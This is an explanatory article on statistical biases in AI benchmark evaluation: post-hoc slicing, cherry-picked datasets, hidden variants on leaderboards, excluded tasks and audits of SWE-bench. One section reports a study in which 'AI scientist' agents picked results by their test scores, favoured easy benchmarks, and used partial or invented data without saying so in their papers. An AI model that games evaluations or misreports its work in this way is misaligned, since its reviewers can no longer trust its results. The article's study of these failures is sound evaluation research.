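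On a benchmark, a shift like this can move the score by several points. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 items are multiple choice, where the model scores 85%, and 600 need a written answer, where it scores 60%. The total is 70%. The analyst filters for questions that contain a number and gets 200 items, 150 of them multiple choice. Even if numbers make no difference to the model, the expected score on this slice is

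$$0.75 \times 85\% + 0.25 \times 60\% \approx 79\%$$

The 9-point gap comes entirely from the format, but the analyst sees the chart label "contains a number" and concludes that the model is good with numbers.

Testing on new questions would not reveal this mistake. If the analyst collects 200 more questions with numbers from the same source, most of them will be multiple choice too, and the model will score about 79% again. Fresh data removes the winner's curse but does not necessarily remove a hidden shift, so an evaluator who checks a slice only by rerunning it on new items may become more confident in the wrong explanation. Each further filter can also add shifts, so a slice made with four filters may differ from the full benchmark in many ways not described in its label.

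One remedy is to reweight the slice so that its mix matches the original. Borland, Zhang and colleagues added this to their tool in *Selection-Bias-Corrected Visualization via Dynamic Reweighting* (2020). Each patient gets a weight equal to their subgroup's share of the original population divided by its share of the slice. In their worked example, an analyst looking for risk factors for opioid abuse filters first for women and then for nicotine dependence. The tool shows that the remaining patients have unusually high rates of lower respiratory disease. Before reweighting, heart failure stands out as a risk factor, with a correlation of well over 0.2. Correcting for respiratory disease lowers this to about 0.18, and heart failure no longer stands out.

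In the benchmark example, each multiple-choice item would get a weight of 0.40/0.75, or 0.53, and each written item a weight of 0.60/0.25, or 2.4. The expected score falls back to 70%. But 50 written items now carry 60% of the weight, so the standard error rises from about 2.8 points to 4.3. Reweighting can correct only for recorded properties, and correcting for many at once leaves tiny subgroups with huge weights. Borland and colleagues' tool warns when the slice differs too much from the original population for the correction to be reliable.

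Whether the analyst should correct at all depends on the claim. A company whose own questions have the same mix of formats as the slice can use the 79% as it is, but that figure doesn't support the claim that the model is good with numbers.

### Software that does the searching

A person clicking through a dashboard might look at a few hundred slices in an afternoon, but slice-finding programs can check far more. SliceFinder works through combinations of properties, starting with simple ones, and reports groups of examples on which a model does much worse than on the rest. SliceLine finds the worst slices using a score that balances a slice's error against its size.

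Thirty yes/no properties, combined up to three at a time, define 34,280 slices. If none of the properties mattered and a program tested every slice at the 5% level, about 1,700 would look different from the rest of the benchmark by chance. SliceFinder limits false discoveries as it searches, and SliceLine lets the user set a minimum slice size, which removes the noisiest candidates. Neither safeguard shows whether a slice has low scores because of the property in its label or because of something correlated with it.

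Newer tools don't need a fixed list of properties. In SemSlicer, an analyst describes a slice in ordinary words, such as "questions that rely on sarcasm", and a language model tags the items that fit. BehaviorBox compares two language models and searches for narrow kinds of text that one of them predicts better, without anyone naming a property first. These tools can find patterns that topic labels would miss, but they also make the number of possible slices practically unlimited. An analyst who isn't happy with "questions that rely on sarcasm" can try "questions with an ironic tone", which will pick out slightly different items and give a slightly different score. Each rewording is another fork, but it feels more like fixing a definition than running a new test.

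### Do AI agents pick the flattering result?

AI agents can now do the whole analysis, including deciding which results to write up. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to take a research project from idea to finished paper.

Machine-learning researchers normally train a model on one part of their data, use a second part (the validation data) to choose between versions, and keep a third (the test data) for a final check. Choosing a version by its test score defeats the purpose of that check, and choosing a slice by its score does so for the same reason.

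Luo and colleagues picked five candidate results from each of 20 research projects. The candidates had the same clear order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices as before. Each system chose a candidate 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed ones.

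| System | Chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores | Chose the candidate with the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores | 31.5% | 49% |

Test scores clearly influenced both systems, and influenced The AI Scientist v2 much more. This happened because both were designed so that the step that picks the most promising result has access to the test scores. The underlying models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current agents, but a better model may not avoid the problem if it is told to find the best result and has access to the test scores.

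The experiment was about choosing between versions of a model, not slices of a benchmark, but Luo and colleagues also found the systems changing which data they used. In a separate experiment, they deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test data, so that an honest method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, only one of which scored above the limit, by a point. The reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping, so this looks more like taking shortcuts than hunting for a good score, though a reader of the paper would be misled either way.

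The AI Scientist v2 also favoured easy tests. Luo and colleagues asked it to choose 4 benchmarks out of 20. When it was shown the best previous score on each, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it wasn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately reported whichever metric looked better.

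Problems like these are hard to spot in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues used a language model to judge whether projects contained any of four flaws, which half of them did. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. For selective reporting, the logs and code raised its accuracy from 53.5% to 70%, but it still missed a third of the cases.

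Even so, an agent's search is easier to audit than a person's. The logs can record every slice it computed, and evaluators can test what it would have done with different data, which is impossible with a human analyst who has already seen the results. They can shuffle the right and wrong marks among the items, so that any link between an item's properties and its mark is due to chance, and run the agent again from the start. If it reports a slice at 87% in half of the shuffled runs, finding such a slice in the real results is very little evidence of a real pattern.

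## Do developers report the subsets that flatter their models?

A developer can make its model look good without searching through thousands of filters, by running it on a few dozen benchmarks and putting the best results in the announcement. Each benchmark is a slice of everything the developer measured, and readers rarely learn how many other slices there were. Researchers have shown that this kind of choice can make a poor method look excellent, but the evidence that AI developers do it is much weaker.

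### How much can the choice of datasets do?

The clearest demonstrations concern time series (sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats or monthly sales), not language models. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) includes a spoof research report about FQT, a method for sorting time series into categories. FQT made fewer errors than the standard method on all 20 datasets in the report, by 2.7 percentage points on average. If the two methods were equally good and someone had chosen the 20 datasets before seeing the results, FQT would win on all 20 about once in a million times.

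The spoof report used real results from a silly method. FQT, or "First Quarter Truncation", throws away the first quarter of every time series and applies the standard method to the rest. Across all 85 datasets in the archive, it reduced the error rate by at least one point on only 19, and on one of the others it raised the error rate by 23 points. The report covered only those 19 datasets, plus one where FQT reduced the error rate by 0.8 points.

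Dau and colleagues, who maintain the archive, wrote the spoof because real papers often report results on only part of the archive without explaining why. For several years they asked users to pledge informally to test on every dataset, but some of those users tested on only a few. They complain that an outsider can't tell whether researchers chose their datasets before or after seeing the results, though they don't accuse anyone of cheating.

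Forecasting papers typically use three to six datasets. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, then looked for the datasets on which each method ranked highest. Six of the methods (46%) ranked first on at least one of the 715 possible sets of four datasets, and 10 (77%) could reach the top three. With three datasets, 54% could rank first and 92% could reach the top three. With six datasets, 77% could still reach the top three.

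These percentages count the methods for which a flattering choice of datasets exists, not how often researchers make such a choice. Roque and colleagues use the term "cherry-picking" even for a random choice of too few datasets. A method's rank varies between datasets mainly because some methods suit some kinds of data, rather than because of luck. One neural network, TCN, ranked from 1st to 13th depending on the dataset. A paper that showed only the datasets where its method did well could be accurate about those and still mislead readers about the rest.

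Evaluators can even reverse a ranking without leaving out any data. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compared 19 methods on sales data from an online marketplace. The method the company was already using came 2nd at forecasting total sales but 17th on forecasts for individual customers.

Language models probably leave less room for this, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each model a single capability number, which predicted benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average $R^2$ was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A developer would therefore struggle to make a weak model look like the world's best just by choosing benchmarks, though it would be easier with a model already close to the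 top. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, but at least one did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Either company could improve its apparent position by leaving out the benchmark where its models did worse than predicted.

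### What do developers highlight?

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists all 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in a single release. Even the most popular, a maths test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to evaluate their own models. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more to tell a story of progress than to make scientific comparisons.

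Developers could produce this pattern by cherry-picking or by choosing benchmarks at random. Suppose each of the 11 developers had an 8% chance of highlighting any given benchmark, and decided before seeing any scores. About 64% of the benchmarks that anyone highlighted would then belong to a single developer, almost exactly the share that Baack and colleagues found. Real choices aren't random, but developers can have many reasons for them besides the scores. The 139 releases include models that produce images, audio or video, which need different tests from a chatbot. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so some of the year's earlier releases could not have used them. The study also left out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers may report more results.

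To show that a developer cherry-picked, someone would need the scores it left out and, ideally, a record of when it chose which ones to report. Sometimes the less flattering scores are further down the same page. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) highlights a score of 96.7% on the telecom part of τ2-bench, which tests whether a model can use software tools to help customers. A table at the end of the page gives the scores for two other parts, along with those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

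| Part of τ2-bench | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 96.7% | 58.2% | 38.5 |
| Retail | 81.1% | 80.2% | 0.9 |
| Airline | 62.6% | 64.8% | −2.2 |

The main text discusses only the telecom result. A lead of 38.5 points is much too large to be luck, so GPT-5 was far better at the telecom tasks. But its average lead across the three parts was 12.4 points, so a reader who took the telecom result as typical would think tool use had improved about three times as much as it did on average.

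OpenAI had another reason to highlight this part. It was only two months old, and no model in the original publication had scored above 49%. Nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI chose it for its novelty or for its score. This is a documented case of a developer giving the most prominence to its most flattering slice, though OpenAI also published the other two results, so a careful reader could correct the impression.

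### A statistical test for strategic reporting

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of selective reporting across the whole industry. Their method assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this equation to many scores at once puts all the models on one scale, even if they took different tests.

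They then divided the benchmarks into two groups. One contained benchmarks on which at least one of eight major developers had publicly reported a score, and the other contained benchmarks that none of them had reported. To keep the groups about equally difficult, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, and took the nine reported and ten unreported ones with results for the most models. They estimated each model's capability from each group separately. If developers favour benchmarks that flatter their models, or train their models to do well on the benchmarks they report, the reported group should give higher estimates. (The two estimates need a common scale, so one benchmark had to be in both groups. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with different benchmarks in this role.)

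The reported group gave higher estimates, but only by 0.12 units on average. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two or three months of progress. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each shared benchmark and measured the gap each time. Random splits often produced gaps about as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. Ho and colleagues concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of developers optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores strategically.

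That is some evidence against a large effect across the industry, but the test could easily miss a moderate one. With so few benchmarks, the gap would have needed to be roughly 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant, judging by the average p-value of 0.22. Even the observed gap of 0.12 units would matter when comparing leading models, because the ten most capable were within about 0.2 units of each other.

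The test is also poorly suited to detecting what seems the most likely kind of cherry-picking, in which each developer reports the benchmarks that favor its own models. A benchmark counted as reported if any of the eight developers had ever reported a score on it. Suppose Anthropic reports a coding benchmark because Claude does well on it, and Google reports an image benchmark because Gemini does well on that. Both benchmarks count as reported for both companies' models, so each company's good result is averaged with its bad one, and the advantage from choosing benchmarks largely cancels out. A better test would compare, for each developer, its models' results on the benchmarks it reported with independent results on those it left out.

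Two other features of the method make an effect harder to find. If every model did unusually well on the reported benchmarks, the equation would mostly treat those benchmarks as easier, rather than the models as overrated. Ho and colleagues also avoided collecting data on models that someone had heavily optimised for a particular benchmark. That makes sense for measuring general progress, but it removes some of the cases where a gap would be largest. (Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the work and employed two of the five authors.)

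### Hidden model variants

Researchers have better evidence of developers choosing among versions of a model. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and it ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some developers test many variants in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in one month before it released Llama 4.

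Trying many variants of a model on a fixed test and reporting the best score is the closest documented parallel to post-hoc slicing, in which an analyst tries many subsets of items on a fixed model. In both cases, readers see a high score without knowing how many tries it took. If a developer tried 27 equally good variants and their errors were independent, the best score would be too high by about 2.0 standard errors on average.

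Some of the variants may really have been better, and there is nothing wrong with releasing the best one. A developer could avoid the winner's curse by rescoring the chosen variant on new votes alone. But Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the public leaderboard was the one customers could use, and new votes wouldn't fix that. They recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this, and that they submitted their own private variants to measure the advantage.

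Yang and Chen asked how much hidden variants could matter on a different site, the Open LLM Leaderboard. They examined 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it, and 391 of them lacked statistical support even before correction for hidden variants. The typical gap between neighbours was only about a sixth of its standard error. So for nearly all of these rankings, the gap was too small to mean much, whether the developer tried one variant or 27.

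Only the claims for the top three models passed an ordinary test. Yang and Chen then assumed that the developer had tried 27 variants, a number they took from Chatbot Arena, and that the scores of any two variants had a correlation of at least 0.56. Under these assumptions, two of the three claims were no longer supported, and the other fell outside the range where their method works. A cruder correction, which is valid whatever the correlation, still supported that remaining claim. Yang and Chen don't claim that anyone tested hidden variants on this leaderboard. On a later version of it, one of the top five claims was still supported after every correction in their main analysis.

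The number of hidden variants is usually unknown, so Yang and Chen ask how many variants a developer could have tried before its published lead stopped being good evidence that any of them beats the rival. That number depends on how similar the variants are, because similar variants, like overlapping slices, offer fewer independent chances of a lucky score. Yang and Chen draw a sensitivity curve that shows the largest tolerable number of variants for each level of similarity. They measure similarity by the lowest correlation between any two variants, because an average could hide one unusual variant with its own chance of a lucky score.

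Under the simplest version of the curve, the first-place model's lead would survive 13 to 17 variants if the lowest correlation is between 0.42 and 0.56. It would survive 27 variants only if the correlation were at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the other quantities that Yang and Chen estimated. An outsider can't check whether the correlation is that high, and even a developer with all the data could get confusing answers. In one family of variants that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the typical correlation was 0.90 across all the individual questions but 0.46 for the combined score that mattered for ranking. The correlation for the combined score rose to 0.92 when they treated the subjects in one benchmark, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample.

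The same question is useful for slices. If a model's true rate is 70% everywhere and the slices are non-overlapping sets of 30 items, the contract-law score of 26 out of 30 is significant at the 5% level only if the analyst looked at one slice. With two slices, the chance that at least one scores this high is 5.9%. A score of 27 would be significant with up to five slices, and a score of 28 with up to 24. A reader who doesn't know how many slices the analyst tried can still judge whether the number was probably 24 or fewer. This works less well when each step of the search depends on the last, and Yang and Chen's guarantee also excludes variants that a developer creates in response to earlier benchmark scores.

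### Tasks left out for technical reasons

Some results are missing for innocent reasons. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, uses only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The other 16 don't run reliably on its computers, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. For example, some need network access and others rely on incompatible software versions. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks, but it fixed the problems and used all 500 for later releases.

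OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on this benchmark, up from 69.1% for o3. According to a footnote, the scores cover 477 tasks and leave out 23. OpenAI gives two slightly different reasons for the omission. In the footnote, it says the tasks "could not run on our infrastructure", but under the chart it refers to tasks "whose solutions did not reliably pass". If "solutions" means the benchmark's own reference solutions, the choice had nothing to do with how well GPT-5 did.

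Other signs also suggest that the reason was innocent. OpenAI lists all 23 tasks by name, so anyone can run them and check. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had already used 477 tasks for o3 and o4-mini. If these were the same tasks, it didn't choose them to suit GPT-5.

Whatever the reason, it is easy to calculate how far the missing tasks could move the score. If a fraction $f$ of the tasks is missing, then

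$$s_{\text{reported}} - s_{\text{full}} = f\,(s_{\text{reported}} - s_{\text{missing}})$$

where $s_{\text{full}}$ is the score on all the tasks and $s_{\text{missing}}$ is the score the model would get on the missing ones. For GPT-5, $f$ is 23/500, or 4.6%. If it would have failed all 23 tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be 71.5%, and if it would have solved them all, 76.1%. If it would have solved about half, the full score would be about 73.8%. The missing tasks have to be much harder than the rest to make much difference: to inflate the score by one point, GPT-5's success rate on them would have to be about 22 points lower.

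The table shows the limits for a model that scores 80% on the tasks it was given, in percentage points.

| Evaluator | Tasks missing | Most the score could be too high | Most it could be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Epoch AI | 16 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI, for GPT-5 | 23 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The actual effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI found that leaving out the 16 tasks it excludes would lower GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one model had already solved 11 of the 16, so they were not all impossible.

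The missing tasks can't explain GPT-5's lead over o3, assuming that OpenAI scored both models on the same 477. Even if o3 would have solved all 23 missing tasks and GPT-5 none of them, GPT-5 would still be ahead by 0.9 points on the full benchmark. A comparison with another company's model is less secure. If a rival scored 74% on all 500 tasks, GPT-5 would appear to be 0.9 points ahead, but it would actually be behind if it solved fewer than 13 of the missing 23. As noted earlier, many new top scores on SWE-bench Verified have beaten the old one by less than that. (Epoch AI also estimates that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks have errors, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.)

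Developers have more room to improve a score by changing how they run the test. A scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent, including its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, and notes that the same prompt didn't help o3. OpenAI doesn't say how many other prompts it tried.

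## What happens when test items are dropped because models failed them?

Epoch AI leaves some tasks out of SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its computers. Dropping items because a model failed them is different, because the model's results then determine which items are scored. By contrast, whether a question is about contract law doesn't depend on whether the model gets it right. When a slice is defined by the results, its score can be badly wrong even if the analyst looked at only that one slice.

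Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 items right. A reviewer reads the 300 failures and throws out 100 of them as unfair. The score rises from 70% to 78% (700/900). All 100 may have been unfair, but the reviewer didn't look for unfair items among the 700 the model got right, so the review could only raise the score.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In each SWE-bench Verified task, a model must change the code of a real software project, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

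In about 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In about 26 tasks, the tests checked for things missing from the description, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one. The other seven or so had miscellaneous problems.

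OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 59% of the tasks the engineers reviewed and 16.4% of the benchmark. The 16.4% is a minimum, because the engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks.

The 59.4% is still useful as a measure of how often a task is flawed when o3 struggles with it. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. Reviewing failures is also the quickest way to find tests that reject correct solutions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have the wrong answer key, and a model gets 90% of the sound items right and all of the faulty ones wrong. It fails 97 sound items and 30 faulty ones, so a reviewer can find every faulty item by reading 127 items instead of 1,000.

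OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark rather than publishing corrected ones, partly because it found that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. A corrected score would depend heavily on how many of the flawed tasks the model had solved. A model that scored 80.9% on all 500 tasks could score anywhere from 77% to 97% on the 418 left after removing the flawed ones.

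Models do solve some of the flawed tasks. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, but *SWE-bench*, an online reference page, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, so it must have solved more than 50 of them. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that had seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning named that parameter and roughly which version of the software introduced it.

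### What does an audit of failures miss?

Tests can also accept wrong solutions. The benchmark records these as passes, so an auditor who reads only failures never sees them.

Suppose a model truly solves 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%. The tests wrongly reject 30 of its correct solutions and wrongly accept 50 incorrect ones, so its reported score is 370/500, or 74%. The table shows what happens if an auditor finds and corrects every marking error in the results they check.

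| Results the auditor checks | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Failures only | 80% |
| Passes only | 64% |
| Both | 70% |

The auditor who checks only failures makes 30 valid corrections, but the corrected score is further from the true score than the original was. Dropping the 30 tasks instead of re-marking them gives nearly the same score, 370/470, or 79%.

Incorrect patches seem to pass often on SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed, from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard. They used language models to write tests for code that the original tests didn't reach. They also generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. In one task, the software has to convert a password to a string, but the original tests try only passwords that are already strings, so 25 patches without the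 conversion pass.

The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the patches. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that were too closely tied to the reference solution, but any that remained would have rejected some correct patches. Because they re-tested only patches that had passed, their corrections could only lower scores.

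Human reviewers were also stricter than the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, four maintainers of three software projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Scores based on their decisions were about 24 points lower than the benchmark's. The 24 points are adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had adopted. But they could reject a patch for poor style, so not all of the 24 points come from wrong solutions.

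METR's main analysis assumes that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had them review 31 failing patches covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task. OpenAI's much higher count, 82 flawed tasks out of 138, measures whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR measured whether they had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. These can differ because a patch can fail an unfair test and also contain a real bug. METR's sample was also small, so its 4% rate (1 in 27) has a Wilson interval of about 1% to 18%.

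### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too, but chose the tasks to review differently. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

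| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Why OpenAI reviewed a task | o3 did not solve it consistently | An automated filter flagged it |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks found to be flawed | 82 | 200 (agents), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59% | 70%, 87% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27%, 34% |

OpenAI summarises the second audit by saying that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. A reader who remembers "59%" from the first audit might conclude that the newer benchmark is about twice as good. But the 30% is a share of the whole benchmark, and the matching figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16%. By that measure, OpenAI found nearly twice as high a rate of flaws in the newer benchmark, and it withdrew its recommendation. (Even this comparison is rough, because the two audits searched in different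 ways and both figures are minimums.)

The second audit could also find tests that were too lenient. The agents chose this as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The true share may be higher, since the filter used records of failed attempts and nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks it didn't flag. A random sample avoids this bias. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post published the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, reports that lenient tests were among the most common faults in an audit of 100 random tasks.

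### Hard subsets

Evaluators sometimes do the opposite and keep only the items that models failed. When the best models get nearly everything right, a benchmark no longer separates them, and a "hard subset" is an easy way to make it useful again. But the subset is biased against the models whose failures were used to select it.

Suppose model A has a 90% chance of success on each of 500 easy items and a 50% chance on each of 500 hard ones, so it scores about 70%. It fails about 50 easy items and 250 hard ones. An evaluator makes these 300 items into a hard subset, on which A's score is 0% by construction. If $p_i$ is A's chance of success on item $i$, and the evaluator now runs A on the subset again, its expected score is about

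$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)} = \frac{500 \times 0.09 + 500 \times 0.25}{500 \times 0.1 + 500 \times 0.5} = \frac{170}{300} \approx 57\%$$

Model A's score rose from 0% to 57% even though the model had not changed. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of results picked for being extreme to be less extreme the next time. A new model B with the same abilities would also score 57%, and an evaluator who compared that with A's original 0% would wrongly report a large improvement.

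Running A again before comparing the two models removes this error, as does choosing the items based on many runs instead of one. OpenAI ran o3 64 times, so luck had little effect on which tasks it appeared to struggle with.

Re-running the models doesn't help if they fail on different items. Suppose A and B each get 700 of 1,000 items right, and each model's 700 stay the same on every run, but A's 700 differ from B's. If the correlation between their item scores is 0.5, which is typical of real models, they share 195 of their 300 failures. On the subset of A's failures, B gets the other 105 right and scores 35%, while A scores 0% however often the evaluator runs it. On the subset of B's failures, the scores would be reversed.

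Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models that are now very old. They used each model in turn to filter out the easy items from four datasets, then ranked all 18 on what was left. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter was a copy of the same model, and none rose. The two copies were trained separately, so bad luck on a single run can't explain the fall.

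The filtering also made the rankings unstable. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The filtered scores were so close together that a few items could change a model's rank. Human annotators had also disagreed about the correct label for many of the surviving items. Some of these items may have been difficult, but others may have been ambiguous or mislabelled. In the earlier example with 30 wrong answer keys, faulty items made up 3% of the full benchmark but would make up 24% of a hard subset.

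BIG-Bench Hard is probably the best-known hard subset. It contains 23 of the more than 200 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models in which each "task" is a set of questions. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the selection rules. Most did not depend on how models performed, and excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or answers that were neither multiple choice nor checkable by exact match. The last rule excluded any task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater.

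Regression to the mean should be small here because the rule used scores on whole tasks, and even a task with 103 examples has a standard error of only about 5 points. But by definition, no model in the original results beat the average human on any of the 23 tasks, so this result is little evidence of how those models compared with people in general. A newer model that beats humans on ten of the tasks has clearly improved on those ten. It may have become worse at tasks where older models already beat humans, but the subset doesn't include those tasks.

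The later progress on BIG-Bench Hard is too large for selection to explain. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the best models had passed 90%. They replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one, and kept revising until two of Google's Gemini models each scored below 70% on every task. One of these models handled long true-or-false expressions easily by running them as Python code, so the researchers replaced some of the "True" and "False" values with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."

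Kazemi and colleagues warn that this may make it impossible to compare the two Gemini models fairly with others. The stronger of the two scored 20.2% overall, against 44.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini, and these scores don't show how much of the gap comes from how the test was built. Still, most of the tasks were hard for other models too. Even o3-mini scored above 70% on only four of the 23.

A milder filter drops the items that every model gets right. If these make up a fraction $f$ of the benchmark, a model's score changes from $s$ to $(s-f)/(1-f)$. When $f$ is 0.6, scores of 90% and 85% become 75% and 62.5%, so the gap widens but the order can't change. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) mainly dropped items that seven leading open models all answered correctly and confidently. This and some smaller filters removed 69%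 of one science benchmark, and the ranking of 29 models barely changed. Gupta and colleagues warn that any mislabelled items would make up a larger share of what remains.

### When is it fair to remove an item?

An evaluator can fairly remove an item for a flaw that would count against it no matter which models passed or failed it. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes OpenAI's original screening, which came close to this. OpenAI took 1,699 random tasks from the older SWE-bench and had three software developers judge each one from its description and tests, without using any model's results. It removed 68.3% of the tasks.

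OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new benchmark had a larger share of easy tasks, which could have explained the rise, so OpenAI also compared scores on tasks of similar difficulty. Scores rose within those groups too, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

But criteria chosen without looking at the results can still be one-sided. The developers had to rate whether each task's tests might reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that accepted wrong solutions only in a free-form field for other major problems. A screening like this will tend to raise scores, even though nobody looked at which tasks the models had failed. It also missed all 82 flawed tasks from the 2026 audit. Some flaws are hard to notice until a sensible solution fails.

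Evaluators therefore have good reason to use results to decide which items to check, as long as they don't use them to decide which items are flawed. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) do this with results from dozens of models in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Like Ho and colleagues, they assume that a single number can sum up each model's ability. Better models are then more likely to get any given item right, so models that get one item right should tend to do better on the others. If they tend to do worse, something may be wrong with the item. One prompt in a safety benchmark used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that misunderstood it and wrote about a real bird scored better on it.

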